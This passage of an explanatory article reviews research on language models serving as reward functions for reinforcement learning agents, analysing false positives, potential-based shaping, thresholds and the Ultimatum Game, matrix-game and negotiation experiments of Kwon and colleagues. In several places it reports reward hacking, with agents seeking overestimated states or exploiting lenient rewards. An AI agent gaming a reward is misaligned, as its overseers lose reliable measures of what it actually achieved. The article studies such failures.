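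In their setting, the game gives the agent a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and the similarity score is an extra reward for following written instructions along the way. They treat this score as an estimate, h(s), of the best return available from state s, V\*(s). With γ = 0.9 and the goal ten steps away, V\*(s) is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the reward model credits the agent with a sub-task it hasn't finished, so that the goal seems five steps away, h(s) is about 0.59. A false positive is an overestimate of V\*(s), and a false negative is an underestimate.

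The argument then uses a result from earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, which splits the agent's shortfall from the best possible return into two parts. One comes from imperfect learning and the other, called bias, from the extra reward. Two quantities limit the bias:

- B₁ adds up V\* − h along the path of the best policy, so it grows when h is too low.
- B₂ adds up h minus the best return available under the modified reward, along the agent's own path.

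The function h is pessimistic if, in every state s, the best action's immediate reward plus the discounted h of the next state is at least h(s). Huang and colleagues show that B₂ is then zero or negative, so B₁ alone limits the bias. A single overestimate can break this condition. B₂ can then grow without a known limit, because the agent seeks out overestimated states and so visits them more often.

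This compares only upper limits on the shortfall, and underestimates also have a drawback because they raise B₁. The proof also assumes that definite states mark the completion of each instruction. "Grab the key" fits this assumption, but versatility fits only if the state includes every offer so far.

Huang and colleagues ran an experiment in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must collect a key before leaving through a door. They read the agent's position directly from the game and built three simulated reward models, so that they could control the errors exactly. The first was perfect and rewarded each sub-task at the right place and in the right order. The second also gave small rewards for coming within some radius of the right place. The third rewarded sub-tasks regardless of order. Most agents also received an exploration bonus for seeing new things. The table shows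 how often agents reached the exit and the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns sooner.

| Rewards added to the game's own | Area under the curve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | all failed | 0% |
| Perfect instruction rewards | 0.287 | 100% |
| Exploration bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| Bonus and perfect instruction rewards | 0.608 | 100% |
| Bonus and rewards for coming close | 0.183 | 73.3% |
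| Bonus and rewards in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Agents rewarded for coming close to a target fell off cliffs more often, since a fall could take them past one. Agents rewarded for following the instructions in any order kept walking towards the locked door without the key, though the door came last in the instructions. Huang and colleagues treat the run with only the exploration bonus as the extreme case of false negatives, because the agent never gets a reward for following an instruction. That run did far better than either run with false positives.

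That comparison depends on the agent having other rewards. When a prompted reward is the only one, as in the 2023 experiments by Kwon and colleagues, a model that misses every success gives a constant reward of 0, and the agent learns nothing. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks have extremely rare rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives. In a second experiment, they removed x% of the rewarding states in one version and added small false rewards over x% of the map in the other. The false positives did more damage, but the two percentages measure different things, and x% of the map can include many more places than x% of the rewarding states.

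Their trained reward models also illustrate why test accuracy is a weak guide to how well an agent will learn. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, one model reached a precision of 0.98, meaning that only 2% of the rewards it gave on held-out data were false positives. The agent trained with it scored 10.8, against 16.8 for an agent without it. Huang and colleagues blame the lower score on false positives in unfamiliar situations. They also found that a fixed list of instructions suits Crafter badly, so labelling errors do not account for all of the loss.

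### Rewarding changes in a score

Rewarding only changes in a score, the remedy for stalling mentioned earlier, can also limit the harm from wrong labels. Potential-based shaping treats the score as a potential, Φ(s), and adds this term to the existing reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The terms cancel in pairs over an episode. If the potential is 0 at the end, their discounted sum is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This sum is the same for every policy, so shaping doesn't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this holds however wrong Φ is. For example, let γ = 0.9 and suppose Alice moves from a potential of 0 to a potential of 2, and then to the end. She receives 1.8 and then −2, which discounts to −1.8, for a total of 0. If she waits one move at 2, she receives −0.2 for the wait, and the discounted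 total is still 0.

If Alice's existing reward is her points, and the potential is a language model's score for versatility, shaping might change how quickly she learns, but the best policy will still be the one that earns the most points. A user who wants the language model to decide what counts as good behaviour therefore has to give up the guarantee that its judgements won't change the best policy.

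Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, use the idea without an existing reward. A language model compares consecutive states and picks the better one, its choices train a scoring model σ, and the agent's reward is

r(sₜ) = σ(sₜ) − σ(sₜ₋₁)

The guarantee doesn't apply here because the formula has no discount factor and there is no underlying task reward. The agent can still learn to seek out a final state with a wrongly high score. In most tasks, Lin and colleagues also had to subtract a small penalty at every step to prevent reward hacking, but their method was less sensitive to the size of the penalty than one that used the score directly as the reward.

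Asking the same question several times also helps. If the model picks state a over state b in a fraction c of its answers, the best-fitting scores for the two states differ by ln(c / (1 − c)). This difference is 2.2 when c is 0.9 and 0 when c is 0.5, so the less consistent the answers are, the less they affect the reward.

In three grid worlds with up to two locked doors, GPT-4 ranked at least 98% of state pairs correctly, while Mixtral, a smaller model, ranked 60% to 76% correctly. With GPT-4's rankings, agents learned faster from score differences than from direct scores. With Mixtral's, every method failed in the two grids with locked doors. Querying Mixtral five times per pair gave the best results in all four tasks where Lin and colleagues tried this. In a simulation with rankings that were only 60% accurate, ten queries per pair brought agents close to the best possible return. The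 simulated errors were independent across repeats, so ten answers favour the right state 63% of the time and the wrong one 17%, and tie otherwise. A model at temperature 0 would give the same answer ten times, so repeating the query would not improve accuracy.

### Requiring a confident "yes"

Another remedy is to reward an episode only if the model gives "yes" a high enough probability. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLAW* for a robot arm that stacks blocks, scoops peanuts and wipes a whiteboard. They used a small model that reads video and text. Prompting alone did not make it accurate enough, so they fine-tuned it on robot attempts labelled as successes or failures, which makes it a learned reward model.

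Guo and colleagues checked 40 attempts by hand. Asked for a plain yes or no, the judge accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so its true positive rate t was 0.68 and its false positive rate f was 0.44. They then required a probability above 0.8 and report that false positives dropped substantially. A stricter threshold can only turn acceptances into rejections, so t can fall too, and the change helps a reinforcement learner only if f falls enough to compensate. A lower t mattered less for their robot, which learned by imitating accepted attempts. With 500 attempts generated for each task in each round, a false negative just meant one fewer example. Their ablations varied the amount of data but not the threshold, so they don't show how much the threshold contributed to the robot's improvement.

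Huang and colleagues tested a threshold more directly. They set it so that about 90% of known successes would pass, and gave the reward only once for each instruction, which also removes the agent's incentive to linger. In a grid world, this raised one agent's score from 12.4 to 31.2. In Montezuma's Revenge it made almost no difference (0.142 before and 0.137 after), perhaps because the game already has too few rewards, so reducing them further helps little.

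Whether a threshold would catch Alice's alternating offers depends on how confident the model is in its wrong answers. A threshold of 0.8 would work if the model gives "Yes" a probability of about 0.6 for those negotiations and 0.9 for versatile ones, but no threshold can separate the two if it gives both 0.95.

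## One-step games: the Ultimatum Game and four matrix games

Kwon and colleagues ran two experiments with games that end after one action. They used the Ultimatum Game to test few-shot prompts and four matrix games to test zero-shot prompts. A formula gives the true reward in both experiments, so they could check every label and every trained agent.

### Five ways to respond to an offer

In the Ultimatum Game the agent is the Responder, who gets nothing after rejecting an offer. A Responder who cares only about money therefore accepts any offer above zero. This is also a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. But people often reject low offers, giving up money to punish the Proposer. Kwon and colleagues used this finding from behavioural economics to define five user objectives, which the table applies to two offers. The dollar rules concern only unfair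 offers, defined here as those below half.

| User objective | $40 out of $100 | $150 out of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject less than 30% | Accept | Reject |
| Reject less than 60% | Reject | Reject |
| Reject unfair offers below $10 | Accept | Accept |
| Reject unfair offers below $100 | Reject | Accept |
| Reject anything except exactly half | Reject | Reject |

The 60% user is the strangest of the five because she rejects an even split. The question in the prompt is about punishing selfishness, so the language model has to count a 50–50 offer as selfish for her.

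Kwon and colleagues generated ten random splits as examples for the prompts. They used the same splits for the 30% and 60% users, and likewise for the $10 and $100 users, so the offers alone did not indicate the cut-off. The single-example prompt contained one of the ten splits and an explanation. They trained each DQN agent three times, with different random seeds, on GPT-3's stored answers to 50 separate test proposals. The supervised baseline, a small network with one hidden layer of 32 units, learned from the same examples without the explanation.

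| Source of the reward | Labelling accuracy | Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-3 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Supervised baseline | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| True reward | | 1.00 |

Agent accuracy is almost the same as labelling accuracy for both methods. This is expected when each proposal has one stored label, since the agent learns the labels it gets, right or wrong.

These are averages over the user objectives, and individual results varied a lot (the reported spread is 0.27 for GPT-3's labels and 0.34 for the baseline's). With 50 test proposals, an accuracy of 0.9 for a single objective has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The three seeds mainly measure how much the agent's training varies. They don't narrow that margin much, because GPT-3 ran at temperature 0 and should give the same answers each time.

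### Where the advantage came from

With ten examples, GPT-3 and the baseline labelled about equally well, so the gap in the table must come from the runs with one example.

Ten labelled offers are plenty for learning a cut-off. Suppose they fall at random between 0% and 100% of the money, and a learner puts its cut-off halfway between the highest rejected offer and the lowest accepted one. The gap between those two offers averages about 18 percentage points, so the cut-off is wrong by about 4.5 points on average and mislabels about 4.5% of new offers.

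A single unexplained example gives little information about a user's cut-off. If she rejects 15%, her cut-off might be 16% or 60%. A network trained only on the answer "reject" will probably reject nearly every offer. If the user's cut-off is 30% and offers are spread evenly, rejecting every offer would be right 30% of the time, and accepting every offer would be right 70%.

GPT-3 did well with one example because of the explanation. When Kwon and colleagues removed it, labelling accuracy fell by 31.67 percentage points on average and agent accuracy by 28.8. If the starting point was near 0.91, this leaves a labelling accuracy of about 0.6, no better than the baseline's average of 0.67. (The two averages may not cover exactly the same runs.)

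The single-example prompt works because its explanation nearly states the cut-off, which weakens the case for the method in this game. Kwon and colleagues argue that examples are useful because a user may find it hard to name an exact cut-off, such as 32.4%, but a user who can write "less than $3" can also write the reward in one line of code. With ten examples, where the model has to infer the cut-off, GPT-3 had no clear advantage over a tiny network.

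An explanation can also be ambiguous. If the users in the examples divide $10, "less than $3" fits both a 30% cut-off and a $3 cut-off, but the two rules give different results for an offer of $5 out of $50.

GPT-3 and the baseline both labelled the exact-half objective perfectly, so it adds almost nothing to the comparison. This is presumably because randomly generated splits are hardly ever exactly even, so "reject" is nearly always the right response.

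### Was the baseline a fair opponent?

The comparison favoured the baseline in two ways. The baseline received the splits as numbers, which are easier for a small network to use than text. Kwon and colleagues also kept whichever version of the network scored best on the 50 test proposals. Experimenters normally make this choice on separate data, because a version can score best on the test set by luck. For instance, a network might label every offer "accept" after its first pass through the examples and "reject" after its second. Choosing on the test set would always pick the better of the two, even though the network had learned nothing about the cut-off. The network made only five passes, so there were few versions to choose from, but the choice can only have raised the baseline's score.

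The missing explanation mattered far more, and it put the baseline at a disadvantage because the network received only the example, while GPT-3 also received something close to the rule. A fair comparison would have given the network the cut-off as an extra input or withheld the explanation from GPT-3. When GPT-3 was tested without the explanation, its accuracy fell to around 0.6.

The experiment shows that a language model can use a sentence of explanation to label new cases, which a conventional classifier can't do. It doesn't show that GPT-3 was better at learning a preference from labels alone.

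### Four objectives in four matrix games

The prompts in the other experiment contain no examples, only the payoffs for a game's four possible outcomes and a question. The games are standard ones from game theory:

- In Battle of the Sexes, two people want to go out together but prefer different places.
- In Stag Hunt, both do best by cooperating, but hunting alone is safer.
- In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each would like to go straight while the other swerves, and the worst result is a crash.
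- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated.

Write r and c for the two players' payoffs. The four objectives are then:

- Total welfare: r + c is as large as possible.
- Equality: r = c.
- Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls: the smaller of r and c is as large as possible.
- Pareto-optimality: no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off.

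In the version of Chicken that Kwon and colleagues used, the objectives pick out these outcomes:

| Payoffs | Total welfare | Equality | Rawlsian fairness | Pareto-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | Yes, total 4 | Yes | Yes, minimum 2 | Yes |
| (1, 3) | Yes, total 4 | No | No, minimum 1 | Yes |
| (3, 1) | Yes, total 4 | No | No, minimum 1 | Yes |
| (0, 0) | No, total 0 | Yes | No, minimum 0 | No |

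The crash, (0, 0), counts as equal because both players get the same payoff. An agent that crashes every time would therefore have perfect agent accuracy for equality. Hardly anyone who asks for equality wants this, so the true reward is again only a proxy for the user objective.

The agent chooses for both players, since its four possible actions are the four joint outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, it can pick mutual cooperation directly, without the risk that the other player defects. The learning problem is therefore simple and involves no strategy, because the agent only has to try four options and find one that earns a reward.

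### Labels and agents in the matrix games

The prompt presents the outcomes as a multiple-choice question and does not name the game. It tells GPT-3 to think step by step and ends with the start of a definition, such as "Total welfare is", which GPT-3 completes before picking the options that qualify. For comparison, Kwon and colleagues also asked GPT-3 only which options the players should select, without giving an objective. They tuned the wording on Battle of the Sexes until the answers were accurate and then used it for all four games, so only the other three test the wording on games it was not tuned on.

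Several outcomes can be correct, so Kwon and colleagues scored the labels differently here. An answer that includes any wrong outcome scores 0. Otherwise, its score appears to be the share of the correct outcomes it includes. For Pareto-optimality in Chicken, answering only (2, 2) would score 1/3, and adding (0, 0) makes the score 0.

One can check this reading against the scores that Kwon and colleagues report for random guessing. Suppose a guess includes each outcome with probability 1/2, and k of the four outcomes are correct. The guess has to leave out all 4 − k wrong ones, and on average it names half of the correct ones, so its expected score is

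½ × (½)^(4 − k)

This is 1/16 for one correct outcome, 1/8 for two and 1/4 for three. With standard payoffs, the numbers of correct outcomes are as follows, and the averages match the reported scores exactly.

| Objective | Battle of the Sexes | Stag Hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma | Score for random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Equality | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.125 |
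| Rawlsian fairness | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.078 |
| Pareto-optimality | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.172 |

The same counts give the accuracy of an agent that picks an outcome at random. It is k/4 for each game and objective, or 0.45 on average. The main results were:

| Source of the labels | Labelling accuracy | Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, told the objective | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3, not told the objective | 0.19 | 0.54 |
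| Random choice | 0.125 | 0.45 |
| True reward | | 1.00 |

Without an objective, GPT-3 did little better than chance. Kwon and colleagues observed that it often invented payoffs and reasoned incoherently.

The agents did much better than their labels because an agent needs only one correct outcome, while a perfect labelling score requires all of them. If GPT-3 labels only (2, 2) as Pareto-optimal in Chicken, the labelling score is 1/3, but the agent learns to pick (2, 2) because no other outcome earns a reward. If GPT-3 labels both (2, 2) and (0, 0) as Pareto-optimal, the score is 0, but the agent can still do well, because both outcomes earn a reward of 1 and it could learn to pick either. The gap depends on the agent being able to choose the outcome. In the Ultimatum Game it has to respond to whatever offer comes up, so it can't avoid the proposals that GPT-3 labelled wrongly.

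*GTAlign* (2025), which trains language model assistants with ideas from game theory, scores such answers more leniently. Under its instructions for grading a model's explanation of a payoff table, the explanation can get full marks for identifying one action that leads to a Pareto-optimal outcome, and the grader tolerates extra or missing actions. It makes sense to forgive missing outcomes in a reward function, but extra ones are false positives that an agent may learn to pick.

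### Do the scores show that GPT-3 understood the objectives?

Agents trained on GPT-3's labels had perfect accuracy for total welfare and equality, and 75% for Rawlsian fairness and Pareto-optimality, which would mean failure in one of the four games for each. However, it is easy to choose correctly in these games for the wrong reason.

In Chicken, the outcome (2, 2) satisfies all four objectives. Mutual cooperation does the same in Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma with standard payoffs. In Battle of the Sexes, going out together satisfies every objective except equality. A judge that ignored the objective and always named one of these outcomes would be right in 15 of the 16 combinations of game and objective, for an agent accuracy of 0.94. Its labelling score, counting partial credit, would be 0.625. GPT-3 scored 0.88 on agent accuracy and 0.61 on labelling.

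When GPT-3 was given no objective, it didn't choose cooperation by default. When the objective was equality, the agents trained on its rewards were right in every game, including Battle of the Sexes, where the outcomes are equal only if the two people fail to meet. GPT-3 must therefore have changed its answer to fit the objective. But the averages alone can't show that it told the objectives apart. A better test would use payoffs for which each objective has a different answer.

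More recent work confirms that the objectives usually favour the same outcome in these games. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,535 scenarios based on six such games, including all four used here. In 90% of the scenarios, the same outcome was best for total welfare, Rawlsian fairness and a measure that balances total welfare with equality. The exceptions were all versions of Chicken.

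### Changing the order of the outcomes

Kwon and colleagues also tested each game with the payoffs attached to different actions. In the usual version of Chicken, the first option listed pays (2, 2). In the scrambled version, the first option pays (3, 1) and the second pays (2, 2). The objectives depend only on the payoffs, so the correct pairs of payoffs stay the same, and a model that uses the payoffs to choose should do equally well on both versions.

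GPT-3's labelling accuracy fell for most objectives when the order was scrambled. Including the objective in the prompt raised accuracy by 48 percentage points in the usual order and 36 in the scrambled order. The figures in the results table, 0.61 and 0.19, differ by 42 points, the average of those two gains, so they seem to combine both orders. Kwon and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's training data included the games, with particular payoffs attached to particular actions, and that it relied partly on memory.

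Alternatively, GPT-3 may have favoured whichever option came first. In the usual order of Chicken, the first option is right for all four objectives, so a model with this habit would look better than it is. Scrambling the order would lower its score even if it had never seen the game. Cobben and colleagues found such a habit in newer models. In a game where both players had to choose the same option, models mostly chose the first one, and randomising the order lowered their success by 10.5 percentage points on average. The drop was only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

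### A faulty definition of Rawlsian fairness

Because GPT-3 had to define each objective before applying it, Kwon and colleagues could see some of its mistakes. It defined total welfare, equality and Pareto-optimality correctly, but it incorrectly defined Rawlsian fairness as the "maxmin value of the game", the least a player could get if the other player maximizes their own reward.

This confuses two ideas with similar names. Rawls's principle compares outcomes by how well the worse-off player does. The maxmin value in game theory is the highest payoff a player can guarantee, whatever the other does. In Chicken, a player who swerves gets at least 1 and a player who goes straight might get 0, so the maxmin value is 1. Someone looking for an outcome in which a player gets 1 would choose (1, 3) or (3, 1), but the correct answer under Rawls's principle is (2, 2), where the worse-off player gets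 2.

GPT-3 also mislabeled some outcomes even when it had defined the concept correctly. Kwon and colleagues attribute the imperfect labels to its varying ability to work out whether a given outcome fitted the definition. For example, GPT-3 defined Pareto-optimality correctly, but the agents trained for it were right only 75% of the time.

### No learned reward model to compare with

The abstract of the 2023 study claims that agents trained with prompted rewards outperformed agents with learned rewards in all three tasks. The matrix games don't support this claim because they had no supervised baseline. Kwon and colleagues explain in the body of the paper that a zero-shot prompt contains no examples to train one on. They compared their method only with GPT-3 given no objective, which also serves as the baseline for the study's headline improvement of 35%.

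That comparison shows only that GPT-3's answers clearly improve when the prompt names the objective. GPT-3 can hardly be expected to meet an objective that the prompt doesn't mention, and nobody choosing a reward function would consider using such a prompt.

A program can compute all four objectives exactly, so it would have been a more useful comparison than a learned reward model. For total welfare, it adds each pair of payoffs and finds the largest sum. For Pareto-optimality, it compares each outcome with the other three. It costs nothing to run and gives the same answer whatever order the outcomes are listed in. Kwon and colleagues needed such a program to calculate the true reward. The matrix games therefore test whether a language model can recognise a concept from its name, but they don't show a situation in which someone would need the model to supply the reward.

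Computed rewards of this kind also work in more complicated settings. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) trained DQN agents in a simulation where four agents collect berries, eat them or throw them to each other. A program measures each agent's well-being from its health and its supply of berries. An agent earns an extra 0.4 for an action that helps the worst-off agent, and loses 0.4 if it could have helped but didn't. Societies trained with this reward had higher minimum and total well-being than societies trained without it.

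Even with an exact formula, someone has to decide how to turn the concept into a reward. In the berry simulation, the bonus is the same for large and small improvements, so an agent could earn more by helping in several small steps than by giving the same help all at once. Someone would still have to make this decision if a language model supplied the formula.

### How well newer models identify such outcomes

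GPT-3's mistakes with four pairs of small numbers are a poor guide to what current models can do. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of strategic reasoning, reports that the leading models now score almost the same on its easiest games. In 99% of cases, GPT-6 Astra chose an action with zero regret, meaning that no other action had a better expected result. In the hardest third of the games it still did so at least 98.6% of the time, while most other leading models fell to between 87% and 95%.

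*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on games with two players and two actions, the same size as those in the 2023 study. It found that GPT-OSS, a model trained to reason before answering, scored close to the maximum for playing as game theory prescribes. The other models played worse as the games became more complex. Their correlation between complexity and correct play was about −0.4, similar to people's, while GPT-OSS had a weaker correlation of −0.18.

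Models that can find the best action in such games can presumably also find the largest of four sums. But both studies measure how well a model plays, while a reward function has to judge an outcome by someone else's standard. The results of Cobben and colleagues show how widely a model's own choices can differ from such a standard. The researchers described each situation in a story and asked 15 models what to do, without telling them to maximize total welfare. On average, the models chose actions leading to the greatest total in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, 77% of the Chicken scenarios, 57% of the Stag Hunts and 47% of the Battles of the Sexes.

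These figures measure which outcome the models chose, not whether they could recognise the best total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 98% and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2%, though Grok could very likely add the payoffs. When Cobben and colleagues added the payoffs to the stories as numbers, which should make the total easier to see, the models chose the best total less often, by 10.6 percentage points on average. Given only the numbers, without a story, they defected in 91% of Prisoner's Dilemmas. The models seem to have treated the numbers as a cue to pursue their own payoffs. This is less likely when the prompt asks which outcome has the greatest total welfare.

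The way Cobben and colleagues made their scenarios also provides some indirect evidence of recognition. GPT-5.1 wrote 1,816 scenarios, each with payoffs for a specified game, then checked them and kept 1,535. A program then tested whether the payoffs had the right order for the intended game, and 1,530 passed. A model that makes so few mistakes in writing a Prisoner's Dilemma probably has a good grasp of its structure, although its own check missed the five failures.

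### When the objective has a name but the outcomes are not listed

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, came closer to the 2023 test by giving models named objectives. They asked models from 2024 to divide goods among people who value the goods differently, and ran each prompt 100 times. In one of their problems, unlike in Chicken, total welfare, Rawlsian fairness and equality each require a different answer.

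Two people share three goods. The first values them at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25. Giving each good to whoever values it more produces the greatest total, with payoffs of (80, 40). The Rawlsian answer is (45, 65), where the first person gets only the first good. For perfect equality, the first person gets the third good, the second person gets the first good, and nobody gets the second good, so both get 35.

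| Model | Found the greatest total | Found the Rawlsian division | Found the equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 71% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 87% | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 31% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 99% | 40% | 1% |

Equality was the hardest objective here, although GPT-3's agents had met it every time in the matrix games. This is probably because finding an equal division takes more searching. A matrix game has only four pairs of payoffs, so the equal ones are easy to see. Here there are 27 possible divisions, since each good can go to either person or to nobody, and the model has to work out the payoffs itself. Finding the greatest total needs no search because the model can assign the goods one at a time. Hosseini and Khanna found from the models' explanations that the models often did this whatever the objective. They also found models misusing the definitions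 of fairness, as GPT-3 had done.

A reward function only has to judge the outcome the agent produced, which is easier than what these models had to do, so these figures probably understate how well the same models would judge outcomes. But their judgments can still depend on how a problem is laid out. When Hosseini and Khanna asked Gemini for the fairest division in one larger problem, in a fixed format, it gave the same answer 99 times out of 100. After they changed the order of the goods, it gave that answer only 7 times.

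The word "fair" on its own was a poor instruction. When asked for the fairest division in ten problems, people chose one that minimized inequality 31% of the time, and the four models did so 7% to 9% of the time. When Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a list of four or five divisions to choose from, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in every problem tested, but Gemini and Llama still almost never did.

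The matrix-game prompts listed every outcome, so GPT-3 could compare them. A prompt that describes only one finished episode doesn't allow that comparison. If the model's judgments of fairness depend on seeing the alternatives, it may reward an outcome shown alone that it would have rejected from a list.

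## Multi-turn bargaining in a style the user chooses

In the third task of the 2023 study, GPT-3 read one finished negotiation between Alice and Bob at a time and answered whether Alice had bargained in the style the user wanted, rather than comparing a list of outcomes. The game is DealOrNoDeal, which Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2017 along with a collection of negotiations between people. Kwon and colleagues included it as a harder test because the prompt has to contain whole conversations. Language models tend to give more weight to the end of a long prompt, so GPT-3 might have given too little weight to the examples at the beginning.

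### The game and the four styles

Each round has one to four each of books, hats and balls. Each player has a private value from 0 to 10 for each kind of item, and the game limits these values so that nobody can earn more than 10 points. A random draw decides who moves first.

On each move, Alice or Bob chooses one of five dialogue acts instead of writing a sentence. A player can propose a division, insist on one, agree, disagree, or end the conversation, after which both players make a final selection. Kwon and colleagues chose this format because agents that compose free text can drift into degenerate dialogue. A negotiation can last 100 steps. Alice learns through REINFORCE, while Bob has already learned to imitate human negotiators and stays fixed.

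The user can ask for one of four styles, and a formula for each serves as the true reward.

| Style | The true reward is 1 if |
|---|---|
| Versatile | Alice never makes the same proposal twice |
| Stubborn | Alice repeatedly makes the same proposal |
| Push-over | Alice gets fewer points than Bob |
| Competitive | Alice gets more points than Bob |

If the two players get equal points, Alice is neither a push-over nor competitive. This includes every failed negotiation, since both players then get 0. If Alice accepts Bob's first offer without proposing anything, she counts as versatile because she has not repeated a proposal.

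### What the prompt contained

For each style, the prompt contained three negotiations, each followed by a question such as "Is Alice a stubborn negotiator?", a "Yes" or "No" answer, and a short reason. To get these examples, Kwon and colleagues trained an agent to earn as many points as possible, had it bargain with Bob, and made sure the three negotiations did not all have the same label. They then trained Alice on different sets of items and values.

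The first example in the prompt for stubbornness is labelled "Yes". Alice asks for one book, the hat and all four balls, Bob makes a counter-offer, and she repeats the same demand. In the second example, she has the same values and makes the same demand, but Bob accepts at once, so the label is "No". The third is also labelled "No", because she makes three different proposals.

GPT-3 had three sources of information about the user objective (the labels, the reasons attached to them, and the word "stubborn" in the question), while the supervised baseline had only the labels. Kwon and colleagues say that they gave GPT-3 only examples and no definitions, but the reason attached to the "Yes", that Alice repeatedly suggested the same proposal, is the formula for stubbornness almost word for word. The labels in these three examples fit "Bob ends up with nothing" as well as they fit "Alice repeats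 herself".

GPT-3 had another advantage on the push-over and competitive styles, because each transcript ends with the points that both players earned and the model only has to compare two printed numbers. The baseline received the items, the private values, the moves and the final split, but apparently not the points. To label these styles correctly, it had to learn from three examples that a player's score is the sum of each item's count times its value. The baseline therefore probably had the harder problem for these two styles, although Kwon and colleagues describe its structured input as making the problem easier.

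### Labels and agents

| Source of the reward | Labelling accuracy | Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-3 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Supervised baseline | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| True reward | | 0.84 |

These are averages over the four styles and three training runs. Kwon and colleagues measured labelling accuracy during training, on the negotiations Alice was learning from.

The agents trained with GPT-3's labels came within 4 percentage points of the accuracy of those trained with the true reward. Even the true reward produced an accuracy of only 0.84, so most of the GPT-3-trained agents' failures probably come from the short training and not from the labels.

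An Alice who bargained the same way whatever style the user chose would still score above zero, but her average accuracy over the four styles would be at most 0.50. No negotiation can be both versatile and stubborn, or both push-over and competitive, so her accuracies within each pair add up to at most 1. GPT-3's 0.80 is far above the 0.50 limit, so its rewards must have changed how Alice bargained. The baseline's 0.33 is below the limit, so an agent that ignored its rewards might have done just as well.

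The study reports a large spread for each average, such as 0.33 for the average of 0.80. These spreads are close to the standard deviation of individual yes-or-no results, so they are a poor measure of how uncertain the averages are. For example, labels that are right 97% of the time have a standard deviation of √(0.97 × 0.03), or 0.17, and the study reports 0.16 for a set of labels with that accuracy.

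### The versatile style: accurate labels that teach nothing

GPT-3 labelled more accurately than the baseline in every style except versatile, where the two were about equal. The baseline managed this by answering "No" to 96% of negotiations. About 70% of the negotiations really were not versatile, so a judge that always answered "No" would be right 70% of the time. If the baseline's few "Yes" answers fell at random, its accuracy was

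0.96 × 0.70 + 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.68

Such a judge is useless for training Alice to be versatile, because versatile and non-versatile negotiations would have the same 4% chance of a reward. In 250 negotiations, it would give about ten rewards, about seven of them for negotiations in which Alice repeated herself.

Another judge with nearly the same accuracy could still give Alice a useful reward signal. If it labels 70% of the versatile negotiations and 70% of the others correctly, its labelling accuracy is also 0.70, but it rewards versatile negotiations 70% of the time and the others 30% of the time. Alice can learn from that difference. GPT-3's errors must have been more like this, since the agents trained with it were much more versatile than the baseline's.

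Balanced accuracy would have shown the problem. It averages a judge's accuracy on good cases and on bad ones, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%, however often that answer is correct. If the baseline's "Yes" answers were random, its balanced accuracy was (4% + 96%) / 2, or 50%.

These figures also suggest that the baseline did worst on push-over and competitive, the styles for which GPT-3 could read the points off the transcript. In another of the study's tests, the baseline's labelling accuracy on stubbornness was 0.58. If that figure applies here too, and the baseline scored about 0.68 on versatility, then its overall average of 0.50 implies an average of only about 0.37 on push-over and competitive, which is worse than tossing a coin.

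### The competitive style: beating the true reward

For the competitive style, agents trained with GPT-3 did better than agents trained with the true reward. The agents trained with the true reward ended more negotiations without a deal, which is not competitive because both players get 0.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that reward hacking or chance can explain such results. Reward hacking doesn't seem to fit, because an agent that hacks a reward scores well on it, and these agents earned nothing from their failed deals. Chance is more plausible because GPT-3's labels for this style were nearly perfect, so the two sets of agents learned from almost the same rewards, and there were only three runs of each.

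Competitive bargaining is also a gamble, so luck can affect the results. Suppose Alice demands almost everything, closes 70% of her deals and comes out ahead in all of them. Her accuracy is 0.70. If she instead demands a bit more than half, closes 95% of her deals and comes out ahead in 90% of those, her accuracy rises to about 0.86. The second approach earns more of the true reward, but an agent with only 250 negotiations to learn from may settle on the first. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that GPT-3's rewards were better than the formula.

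### How the trained agents bargained

Accuracy measures only whether Alice satisfied the formula for her style. Kwon and colleagues also measured how the agents trained with GPT-3 differed from one another.

| Style | Alice's points minus Bob's | Share of Alice's moves that were unique | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | 0.17 | 99% | 98% |
| Push-over | −2.95 | 82% | 100% |
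| Competitive | 2.92 | 74% | 88% |
| Stubborn | 1.36 | 52% | 82% |

The differences are large and in the expected directions. They also show what each style costs. The stubborn Alice failed to reach a deal in 18% of negotiations, and she finished less far ahead of Bob than the competitive Alice, who closed more deals. The working mother in the study's salary example could well be better off with a competitive agent than with a stubborn one. (The table doesn't settle this, because a lead over Bob is not the same as a high score.)

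The study shows one round in all four styles. The items are again a book, a hat and three balls, with the same private values as in the opening example.

| Style | What happened | Alice's points | Bob's points |
|---|---|---|---|
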